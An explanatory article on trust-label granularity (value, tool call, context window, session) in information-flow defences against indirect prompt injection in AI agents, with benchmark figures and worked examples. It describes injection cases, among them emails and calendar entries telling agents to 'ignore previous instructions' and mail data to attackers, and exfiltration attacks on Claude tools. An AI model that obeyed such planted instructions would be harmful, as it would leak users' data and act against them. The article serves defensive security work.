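# How finely should an AI agent track trust? Values, tool calls, context windows and sessions

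## Agent sessions, injected instructions and trust labels

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as an email client, a web browser or a bank's payment system, to carry out tasks for a person. Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from people other than its user. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, so an attacker can put instructions in one in the hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

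Some defences track which data an outsider could have written and block certain actions that such data may have influenced. The designer of such a defence must choose its granularity, or how much each trust label covers. A label can cover a single value (such as an email address), a tool call, everything in the model's context window at one moment, or the whole session from the user's first request onwards. Coarse labels tend to block legitimate work. Finer labels block less of it, but they are harder to justify because they rely on stronger assumptions about how data moves inside the agent.

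### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by placing it inside a program that runs a loop, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe roughly as follows:

1. The program puts the user's request into a conversation history, after a system message in which the developer has set out the agent's role.
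2. It sends the model the whole history, along with a description of each available tool and its parameters.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that software carry out an operation with stated arguments, such as sending an email with a given recipient and body.
4. If the model has returned a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the history.
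5. The program queries the model again with the longer history, and continues until the model returns a final answer.

To send an email, the model outputs a request as text in a fixed format, and the program around it either executes or rejects the request. Ordinary code can therefore run a security check before execution. The history grows with each step, so a web page that the agent fetched at step 3 is still in the model's input at step 30 unless the program removes it.

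A model's context window is the text it receives when it produces its next output. An agent session is one continuous run of an agent on a user's behalf, from the first request until the program discards its working state. In the simple loop above, the context window contains the whole session so far. That is no longer true when an agent shortens old material or hands parts of the job to other agents, as many do. The planner is whatever chooses the tools to call. Here the planner is the model, though some designs use a separate program or a second model.

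### How an email can redirect a tool call

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker, who needs no access to the user's account, has sent one of those emails. It contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent correctly calls the tool that reads email, and the program appends the messages to the history, including the attacker's. On the next query, the model may write the summary, or it may request an email to the attacker's address. A simple loop will execute that request because the call is well formed and the agent has the user's permission to send mail.

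*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a working attack of this kind against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The user had asked who else was coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contained text disguised as a high-priority administrator directive, which told the model to abandon the calendar lookup and email a stranger. The model replied that it would send the email as requested.

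The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, and *Skill-Inject* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the indirect form. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user typically tries to get forbidden content out of a model. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, who has usually done nothing unusual.

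The weakness comes from how the program presents the conversation to the model. Before each query, the program joins the system message, the user's request and all tool results into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Hofer and colleagues explain that only special markers separate one kind of message from another. The model processes the attacker's sentence with the same mechanism as the user's.

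Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a program pastes them into a query. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before any user input goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

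*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The theorem does not establish how often attacks will succeed, and training does lower that rate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews methods that teach a model to give more weight to trusted instructions, or that mark untrusted text with special tokens, and finds that they reduce the risk without removing it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), attackers have got models to follow instructions inside text tagged as data even after the models were fine-tuned on the tags.

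The theorem also does not rule out new architectures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates, including typed regions of the context and blocks of data that a model could read but not treat as instructions. For agents built on current models, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends enforcement outside the model, by labeling untrusted data with its origin, tracking it as the agent processes it, and checking tool calls against a policy.

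### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label marks whether untrusted parties could have influenced a piece of data. In the simplest scheme, its value is either trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks who may read the data. The result of a public web search is untrusted and public, while a record from a company's internal database is normally trusted and confidential. Most emails from strangers are harmless, but they are still labeled untrusted because a stranger wrote them. Trusted data can also be wrong.

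Labels briefly summarize provenance, the fuller record of where data came from and what it was derived from. Within that record, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a tool's output influenced an agent's decision from whether it gave a good reason for that decision. Output can influence a decision without justifying it, and an integrity label tracks only the influence.

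The computer scientist Dorothy Denning supplied the mathematics in 1976 with a lattice model of secure information flow, which Wang and colleagues count among the foundations of the field. The model puts labels in an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive. Trusted comes below untrusted, and public below secret. Data may move to a place with an equal or higher label, but not to a lower one. When a program computes something from two inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity this gives

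trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

so a single untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted.

Confidentiality labels can be more detailed than public and secret. Costa and colleagues also use the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the sets, because a person should see a combined document only if they may see every part of it. Suppose an agent summarises an internal project plan together with an email from a client:

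| Data | Integrity | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Trusted | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Client's email | Untrusted | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Ben, Chloe |

Ana loses access to the summary because of the email, and Dev loses access because of the plan. Integrity labels can also be detailed, listing everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, since anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result.

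A join never produces a label lower than its inputs, so lowering a label takes a deliberate decision. Endorsement is the decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a given use, for instance after the user has checked and confirmed an account number. Declassification is the equivalent for confidentiality. Costa and colleagues note that asking the user every time is a poor way to do either, because people tire of confirmation prompts and attackers can talk them into approving.

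### From source to sink

Taint tracking passes labels from inputs to everything a program computes from them while it runs. It begins at a source, where data enters, and ends at a sink, where data has an effect. For an agent, the sources are mainly the tools that read email, files and web pages. The sinks that matter most are consequential actions, which are tool calls that change something outside the agent or send data out.

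Costa and colleagues give the rules for a labelled version of the agent loop. The system message and the user's request normally start out trusted and public. Each tool result arrives with a label, which may cover the whole result or differ from field to field. The history takes the join of the labels of all the messages in it. The model's output then inherits the label of everything in the query, because the program cannot tell which parts of the context the model actually used. When a tool runs, its result takes a label that covers everything that went into it:

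label of result = label of the call ⊔ labels of its arguments ⊔ labels of the stored data it reads

Just before a tool runs, the program compares the labels with a policy. One policy in the paper permits a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Another permits a call that sends information out only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

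In the email example, the history is trusted until the agent reads the mailbox. The attacker's message is labelled untrusted, which makes the history and the model's next output untrusted too. If that output is a request to email the attacker, the integrity policy blocks it. The confidentiality policy also blocks it, because the attacker is not permitted to read the user's mail. Neither check involves recognising the attack, so the wording of the injected message doesn't affect the decision.

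The confidentiality policy alone would not be enough. It would let an injected instruction delete a file, because deletion sends no data to anyone. It does limit the damage, since even a hijacked agent cannot send data to people who are not allowed to read it. The integrity policy alone allows confidential data to leave, but only when no untrusted text could have prompted the call, so the user presumably meant it.

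This kind of taint tracking also misses some leaks. It follows data that the agent copies into an argument, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent visits a certain website only when a confidential file shows that a merger is going ahead, the website's owner learns about the merger from the visit. Costa and colleagues knowingly accept this gap. Closing it would in effect forbid the agent from calling any tool with publicly visible results after calling one that could read a secret.

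The integrity policy that blocks the attacker's request also blocks the user's summary for the manager, because both come from the same untrusted history and so have the same label. Some designs avoid this by keeping the text of the emails away from the planner and passing it to a second model that cannot call tools. Others label the recipient's address separately from the body of the message. How much of the user's work the policy allows depends heavily on the size of the unit that carries the label.

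### Longer tasks

The problem gets worse as agents take on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks models can complete using the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's horizon is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

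METR's estimate of how quickly the time horizon doubles looks more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another.

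Time horizons measure hours of human work, mostly on software tasks. They do not measure how long an agent's session runs or how many outside documents enter it. But a job that takes a person several days will usually involve far more reading than a one-hour job. Each additional document gives an attacker another place to leave instructions and may raise the label on the shared history. Researchers call the steady rise of labels during a session label creep, and by the end of a long session it can leave an agent unable to do much.

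### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a common set of tasks and attacks for comparing defences. Both Costa and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues use it. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in online banking. In a typical banking task, the agent must read a text file to get the details of a bill it has to pay. Tasks need up to 18 tool calls.

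Each setting also has its own attacker goals, 27 in all, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases, and later versions have more than 900.

AgentDojo's main measures are utility and attack success rate. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured either with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code computes both by inspecting the simulated mailboxes and accounts after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Both measures are needed because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no user tasks.

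In the first results, from 2024, every model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate injection detector lowered that rate to 8%.

Such figures depend heavily on the attack. Hofer and colleagues compared two automated methods on Qwen3-4B. One, which adjusts the injected text token by token using the model's internal gradients, succeeded 24.1% of the time. The other, which has a second language model write and refine injections in plain English, succeeded 45.2% of the time. Against GPT-5, a much stronger model, the plain-English method succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and 30% of the time when the attacker had four independent tries and needed only one to work.

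## Four sizes of trust boundary, compared on one session

A trust boundary is a line where software has to check data or requests because it trusts one side less than the other. Information-flow control defends an agent by labelling data and enforcing policies on the labels. Everything inside a labelled unit shares one label, so a trust boundary can run only along the edges of units. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the choice of unit among the open challenges for information-flow control in agents.

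### Labelling, checking and resetting

"Session-level defence" and "call-level defence" can refer to any of three design decisions: what carries a label, where the program checks it, and when the label resets. Granularity concerns only what carries the label. Stephen Chong, in lecture slides on information flow, also separates granularity from the time of enforcement. Coarse mechanisms label containers of code and data, such as a process or a function, while fine mechanisms label individual values. Either kind can enforce its rules before or during a program's run.

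A defence can check every tool call and still keep only one label for the whole context window, as the labelled agent loop of Costa and colleagues does. A label can also cover less than the check does. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that labels each variable in an agent's plan but checks the join of all the argument labels in a call, so it rejects the whole call if any argument is insufficiently trusted.

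*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks file changes and network requests as they leave it. Its monitor covers scripts that the agent writes and runs itself, which a check on declared tools could miss. The monitor still tracks the origin of individual values.

A reset starts a new unit with a fresh label. This is safe only if untrusted data either stays out of the new unit or keeps its old label when it enters. *APPA* (2026) attaches the label to a trajectory, the series of steps an agent takes. Each value the agent admits can preserve or tighten that label but never relax it.

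When the policy in KAIROS cannot approve an action, a separate language model or a person may release it. This endorsement covers only that action. The untrusted value keeps its label, so the next action that uses it needs another decision. Hempel and colleagues think this contributes to lost work on longer tasks. In their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks under attack retained 90% of their utility when they continued past one held action and 62% when they continued past two or more.

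### Session, context window, tool call and value

With session-level tracking, one label covers the entire run, including actions the agent takes before it reads anything untrusted. The program has to set the label before the agent reads anything, so it must base the label on what the session is allowed to read. If that includes the open web, the session is untrusted from its first step.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much detail such a label loses with a session that contains a user preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web page excerpt (untrusted and public). The join of the three labels is untrusted and secret, although no single item is both. Zou and colleagues consider session labels sound but unusable for an agent's memory, so they label each remembered item separately. They acknowledge that item labels can be too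 lenient if an attacker obscures where one source ends and the next begins, and they argue for this trade-off without measuring it.

*APPA* uses a milder variant, a running label that starts out trusted and becomes less trusted as the agent reads. It gives the same verdicts as a context-window label as long as nothing leaves the model's context.

At context-window granularity, an output's label is the join of the labels on everything in the model's context when it produces that output. Every tool call in the output and all of its arguments take this label. In *Agent libOS* (2026), the runtime never drops a label just because the model appears not to have used part of the context. Two outputs in the same session can have different labels if the model produced them from different contexts.

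At tool-call granularity, each call has its own label, the join of the label on the choice of tool and the labels on all the arguments. This differs from a context-window label only if the program can label arguments separately, for example because it copies one directly from the user's request and another from a stored search result. If the model writes every argument after reading everything, they all inherit the label of the model's context.

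At value granularity, each argument keeps its own label, and the policy can require trust in some arguments but not others. Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, can require a trusted recipient while letting the message body depend on a web search. Hempel and colleagues apply the same idea to the values that control an action, such as a destination, a recipient or a command to run. They point out that an email summary legitimately contains text from the email, so requiring trust in every value would block ordinary work.

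### A session with four actions

As an illustration, suppose that a user is organising a workshop. In a single request, the user asks an agent to put the date in the calendar, look up nearby hotels and send the results to a colleague, set a reminder that reads "Confirm numbers with the caterer", and pay the caterer's invoice, which has arrived by email. The agent works in this order:

1. It creates the calendar event from the request (action A).
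2. It searches the web for hotels.
3. It emails the results to the colleague, whose address is in the user's saved contacts (action B).
4. It sets the reminder in the user's words (action C).
5. It reads the emailed invoice.
6. It pays the account named in the invoice (action D).

The request and the saved contacts are trusted, while the search results and the invoice are untrusted. The policy blocks any action labeled untrusted. At value granularity, the policy checks only the recipient of an email and the payee of a payment. Nobody attacks this session, so every block stops something the user wanted.

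| Action | Session label | Context-window label | Tool-call label | Value label on recipient and payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: create calendar event | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| B: email results to contact | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| C: set reminder | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| D: pay invoice | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The session label blocks even the calendar event, although at that point the agent has read only the user's request. The context-window label allows the event but blocks everything after the search, because the hotel results stay in the context. The order of the work matters with this label, since the reminder would have gone through if the agent had set it before searching.

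A tool-call label allows the reminder because the reminder's wording comes from the user. It blocks the email because the body contains text from the web. A value label allows both the reminder and the email, since the policy only requires the email to have a trusted recipient and the address comes from the saved contacts.

The payment fails at every granularity. The account number comes from an outsider's email, and an attacker could have sent a false invoice with a different number. More precise tracking would only confirm where the number came from. The agent can make the payment only if someone endorses the number.

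### What the finer verdicts assume

The session and context-window verdicts don't depend on how the model uses what it reads, because the label accounts for any untrusted text that could have reached the model before it chose an action. The verdicts in the two right-hand columns need a further assumption, because the agent has already searched the web when it sends the email and sets the reminder.

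Suppose one of the hotel pages contains an instruction to email the user's salary records to the same colleague. If the planner reads the page and obeys, the recipient's address still comes from the saved contacts, so its value label is trusted and the policy allows the email. The attacker has changed which call the agent makes without supplying the value that the policy checks.

One way to rule this out is to keep the planner from reading the page. The program can keep the search results in a variable and let the planner refer to them by name, or the planner can choose all its calls before the search. The choice of tool then depends only on trusted text, and the finer verdicts hold in full.

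The other way, which Hempel and colleagues take, is to accept a narrower guarantee that covers where a value came from but not why the agent made the call. They note that labels on the planner's context can catch attacks that influence the agent's decisions, which their own threat model excludes. But they also note that, once the planner has read something untrusted, a defence using such labels would block it even from appending a fetched paper's summary to a local file when that was the task. Their monitor recognises a trusted value by matching it against values from trusted sources, so it cannot detect when an attacker has chosen an identical one.

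The narrower guarantee still limits the damage. In the workshop session, an attacker could misuse the saved contacts but could not add a new address or bank account. The amount of protection depends on the tools. A tool that deletes files has neither a recipient nor a payee, so a policy on those two values would never block it.

Comparing the columns only by the number of permitted actions is therefore misleading. If the planner has read the hotel pages, the value label permits three actions and the context-window label permits one, but the context-window label also protects against a hijacked choice of action.

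Fine labels can reflect the reasons for an action if those reasons are visible in a program. In *SPA*, each step's label joins the labels of its inputs with a program-counter label, which represents the circumstances in which the step runs. Programming-language researchers also use program-counter labels, and the fine-grained system in the main theoretical result on granularity includes them.

### Fine and coarse tracking in ordinary programs

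*From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (Vassena, Russo and colleagues, 2019) proves that coarse tracking can allow every safe, ordinary program that fine tracking allows. Researchers had believed for decades that it would inevitably block some of them. The paper defines two small programming languages, one with fine tracking and one with coarse tracking, and shows how to translate any program from each language into the other without changing its results or security labels.

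In the fine-grained language, every value has a label. A pair can hold one secret and one public item, and taking out the public item does not automatically make the result secret. The language also keeps a program-counter label, so when a program branches on a value, everything it computes inside the branch also takes on that value's label.

The coarse-grained language keeps a single current label for the running computation. A program can also hold sealed values, which have labels of their own, and pass them around without looking inside. When it opens one, the current label rises:

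new current label = old current label ⊔ label of the opened value

A program that opens many sealed values therefore suffers from label creep. The remedy is an operation named toLabeled, which runs part of a program as a separate sub-computation. Suppose that the sub-computation starts with the current label *pc*, opens some sealed values, and finishes with a result *v* and a higher label *pc′*. The operation then does two things:

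- it seals *v* under the label *pc′*;
- it restores the current label to *pc*.

Restoring the label is safe because the outer program has not read *v*. It holds only a sealed package, and opening the package will raise the program's label.

To translate the fine-grained language into the coarse-grained one, Vassena and colleagues wrap the translation of every construct in toLabeled, even the reading of a single variable. When a variable is read, the sub-computation opens its value and raises its own label to the join of the current label and the value's label. toLabeled then seals the result under that join, which is the same label the fine-grained language would have assigned.

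The theorem for this direction is that if a fine-grained program starts with the program-counter label *pc* and produces the value *v*, its translation produces the translated version of *v* and finishes with the current label still at *pc*. No label creep remains at the top level, whatever the program reads. Translating in the other direction requires the fine-grained language to have an operation that deliberately raises the program-counter label to imitate the coarse language's loss of precision. The researchers checked their proofs in the proof assistant Agda, using about 4,000 lines of code.

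Both languages guarantee noninterference, which for integrity labels means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change any trusted output. The guarantee applies only to runs that finish, so it does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program stops.

The two approaches are equally expressive but not equally convenient. A programmer using the fine-grained language has to label every input, and can block safe programs by labelling too strictly or let unsafe ones run by labelling too leniently. In an expanded tutorial with the same title, Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022) found that the security proofs for their fine-grained languages were between 43% and 74% longer than those for the coarse-grained ones. This is some of the more concrete support for the common view that coarse tracking is easier to justify.

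An ordinary program carrying out the workshop session could run the hotel search inside toLabeled and receive the results as a sealed value. It could pass that value to an email tool that checks the recipient and the body separately, then set the reminder while its current label was still trusted. A system with one current label would then allow actions A, B and C, as the value label does in the table. The context-window label blocks more because the agent reads everything and makes every decision in a single context.

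### When a language model does the computing

The translation works because the software that runs an ordinary program executes each step and can track which values it uses. In the fine-grained language, if a function ignores its argument, the result does not take the argument's label. No comparable rule exists for a language model, so its output has to take the labels of its whole context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts this with conventional systems, which can track labels at many levels, from processor instructions to whole file systems. Attempts to track labels through the model itself would have to improve on labelling the output with everything in the context.

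A call to a model is therefore a single step that the translation cannot divide. A program can still put toLabeled around the entire call if the call has its own context. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built an agent system that does this, using a programming library with the same design as the coarse-grained language in the theorem. In one example, an agent asks a sub-agent to write a direct message. The sub-agent reads untrusted data, which raises its label, and returns the message as a sealed value. The main agent passes the sealed message to the sending tool without reading it, so its own label does not change. The sub-agent can keep using tools, subject to checks against its raised label.

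Moving from programs to models weakens the security guarantee less than it weakens precision. In their soundness proof, Zhou and colleagues treat the model as an arbitrary function that outputs programs, so the proof does not require the model to resist injected instructions. They show that any property the programming language enforces on all programs that pass its type checker still holds when a model writes some of the code, as long as that code passes the type checker before it runs.

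To test this, the researchers simulated the worst case by forcing sub-agents to carry out any instructions planted in the data they read. They ran 735 attack cases on each of four models, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks. With the policies, the system resisted all 735 attacks on every model. Without them, it resisted 425 to 621, depending on the model.

The policies also reduced the number of user tasks completed in those 735 cases from 494–558 to 294–351. This result differs from the theorem partly because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do next. Suppose the workshop organiser had asked for a reminder only if the search found no hotel with free rooms. The main agent could open the sealed results, which would make its own label untrusted, or leave the decision to a sub-agent whose label was already untrusted. The fine-grained language would also label the reminder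 untrusted, because the program would branch on the search results, and whoever wrote the hotel pages could therefore affect whether the agent sets the reminder.

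## One label for the session or the context window

### Rules for a whole session

Some session-level defences do without labels. They limit what an agent can reach during a session, so that an injected instruction can do little damage even if the model obeys it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to the user's private data
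- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to an attacker

A single connection can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its code-hosting service. The server could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Willison advises people who mix and match tools to avoid the combination entirely. His advice is about which tools an agent has and doesn't address starting a new session.

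Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar limit to each session. An agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must either start a new session with a fresh context window or work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

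Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one property. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), or work in a test environment without real private data (leaving A and C). It could also keep its sending tool but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (leaving A and B).

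A session can also change configuration partway through. In one of Meta's examples, an agent browses the internet without access to internal systems, and then the program turns off the agent's external communication and gives it access to those systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the context. If the program turned communication back on, an instruction in one of those pages could make the agent send internal data out.

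The workshop session from the previous section needs all three properties. A developer could split it into one session that creates the calendar event and sets the reminder without reading anything untrusted, and another that searches for hotels without access to private data. Emailing the results to a saved contact and paying the invoice would still need approval, since each combines an outsider's text with private data and an external effect.

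Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, while property C also covers actions such as deleting files. Posting as simonw (2025), Willison then objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For instance, a hijacked research agent could fill in web forms with spam. Meta does list spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

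### How current products limit a session

Google limits its Chrome agent to two sets of origins (roughly, websites) in each session. The agent can only read content from origins in one set, but can both read and act on origins in the other. The planner proposes origins, and a gating function decides which are relevant to the task. SecurityWeek reports that Google isolates this function from untrusted content. Google Cloud also describes a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and receives only metadata about the action.

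The gating function has many sites to exclude. When the Gemini Spark agent works in the user's own browser, it can access every site the user is signed in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Origin sets also can't separate the three properties when one site supplies them all. A webmail site, for example, holds private messages, displays strangers' text and can send mail. If the task requires the agent to act on that site, the other checks have to protect against a malicious email.

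OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter, optional setting in ChatGPT that limits outbound network requests but makes some useful features unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, web browsing uses only cached content, so no live request leaves the company's controlled network. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* adds that the setting disables Deep Research and Agent Mode and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Even with the setting on, an injected instruction can still make an answer wrong.

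Willison (2026) approved of the design, which removes external communication from the trifecta. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Partial limits on communication have proved easy to get wrong. Willison describes two attacks on Anthropic's products. One targeted Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent that could by default contact only a list of approved domains, which included Anthropic's API. The security firm Prompt Armor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent use the attacker's API key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

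The other attack exploited Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could open addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, and it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

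### Argus and taint in the operating system

Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions whatever the agent reads. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Argus, which starts with looser rules and tightens them after the agent opens a sensitive file. Argus runs in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that programs must go through to open files or use the network, so it can check what a command does without any change to the agent's code.

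Argus uses taint to track sensitive data, so its taint is a confidentiality label. Reading a hostile web page does not taint anything. The taint spreads as follows:

1. A process, meaning a running program, becomes tainted when it opens a file on a sensitive list, such as a login key or a file of cloud credentials.
2. A tainted process taints any file or pipe it writes to. A pipe is a channel that carries one program's output to another.
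3. A process that reads from a tainted file or pipe becomes tainted.
4. Every new process inherits the taint of the process that started it.

Argus keeps separate labels for processes and files, but all tool output passes through one agent process, so in practice those labels soon act like a single label for the session. When a command reads a credentials file and returns output, that output reaches the agent through a pipe and taints it. The taint lasts for the rest of the session and spreads to every command the agent starts afterwards, since the model may have copied the secret into that command.

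What a process may do then depends on where it is sending data. Argus counts only what the user typed as the user's authorization. A language model lists the files and hosts named in the request, and the program discards any that do not appear there word for word. Argus does not accept a host named later in the conversation, because the model might be repeating it from an injected instruction. An administrator can also approve hosts that many tasks need, such as the main Python package repository.

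| Destination | Untainted process | Tainted process |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the user's request | Allowed | Allowed |
| On the administrator's list | Allowed | Reviewed by a model |
| Any other | Reviewed by a model | Reviewed by a model |

Argus holds the connection while a separate language model, the auditor, compares it with the user's request. If the auditor doesn't approve the connection with a confidence of at least 0.7, Argus kills the process that tried to connect and lets the agent continue with its context intact. Argus ends the session after ten such interventions.

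Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent can download packages from the Python repository without review. If an injected instruction makes it try to send a credentials file to an unknown host, the auditor must approve the upload. If the agent prints the credentials to its own context, the auditor must approve even its next routine package download.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios with real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any run.

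| Model | Attacks succeeding without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The share of tasks completed fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. But for the first three models in the table, 53% to 80% of attacks still succeeded when the instructions arrived in local files, search results or web pages. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks use the same file reads and web requests as legitimate work, so stopping them depends more on the auditor's judgement. Argus also does not guarantee protection against attacks that use only authorised operations, such as putting false content in a file the user asked the agent to edit.

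### The running context label

An integrity label on the context window deals with a question that Argus's taint leaves open, which is whether an outsider's text could have prompted an action. The basic taint-tracking planner of Costa and colleagues keeps one label for the whole conversation history and updates it with each new message:

new history label = old history label ⊔ label of the message

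The label therefore cannot fall while the history lasts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read the top three emails in the mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. The integrity labels develop like this:

| Step | Message added | Label of the message | Label of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | Model's call to read three emails | Trusted | Trusted |
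| 3 | The three emails | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | Model's call to send the Slack message | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The policy blocks the call at step 4. The choice of tool and all the arguments are untrusted, even the recipient's name, which the model copied from the user's request.

If the agent next looked up a phone number in a trusted address book, the result would also be untrusted, because a tool's result inherits the label of the call. Data that a tool writes inherits this label too, so a note the agent saved at this point would still be untrusted when the agent read it back.

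The argument that this is sound relies on the history's label always being at least as restrictive as the label of every message in it. This is true when the history contains only the user's request, and each join keeps it true. A trusted history therefore contains no untrusted messages. The model's output depends only on the text it receives, so an attacker cannot have influenced an output the model produced from a trusted history.

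Once the history is untrusted, the policy blocks every consequential action for the rest of the run. All permitted consequential actions therefore come before the first untrusted message, so nothing an attacker writes can add to them or change them.

However, using one label for the whole session or context window can stop an agent before it finishes its task. Suppose an agent checks a folder that normally contains only mail from trusted colleagues. One harmless message from a stranger would make the history untrusted and block the rest of the job.

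The argument holds however poorly the model resists injected instructions, but it assumes that the program has a correct label for every source, an accurate record of what data each tool reads and writes, and a complete list of the consequential tools. It also assumes that the model receives nothing from outside the labelled history. A model that has read only trusted text can still misunderstand the user, and the label does not prevent such mistakes.

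Costa and colleagues describe this way of labelling the model's output as sound but possibly too conservative. In their tests, enforcing the policies reduced the basic planner's success on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%.

### Label creep in numbers

As an illustration, suppose that each item an agent reads has the same probability *p* of being untrusted, independently of the others. The probability that the context is still trusted after *n* reads is

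(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that a read is untrusted | After 5 reads | After 20 reads | After 50 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.01 | Below 0.001 |

Even when only one read in twenty is untrusted, a session with 50 reads has an 8% chance of ending with a trusted context.

The effect on the agent's work is easier to see by counting actions. Suppose that the agent attempts one consequential action after each read. The expected number of permitted actions is

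(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05, this gives about 12 permitted actions out of 20, 18 out of 50 and 19 out of 100. The total never exceeds 19, so doubling an already long session adds almost no permitted actions.

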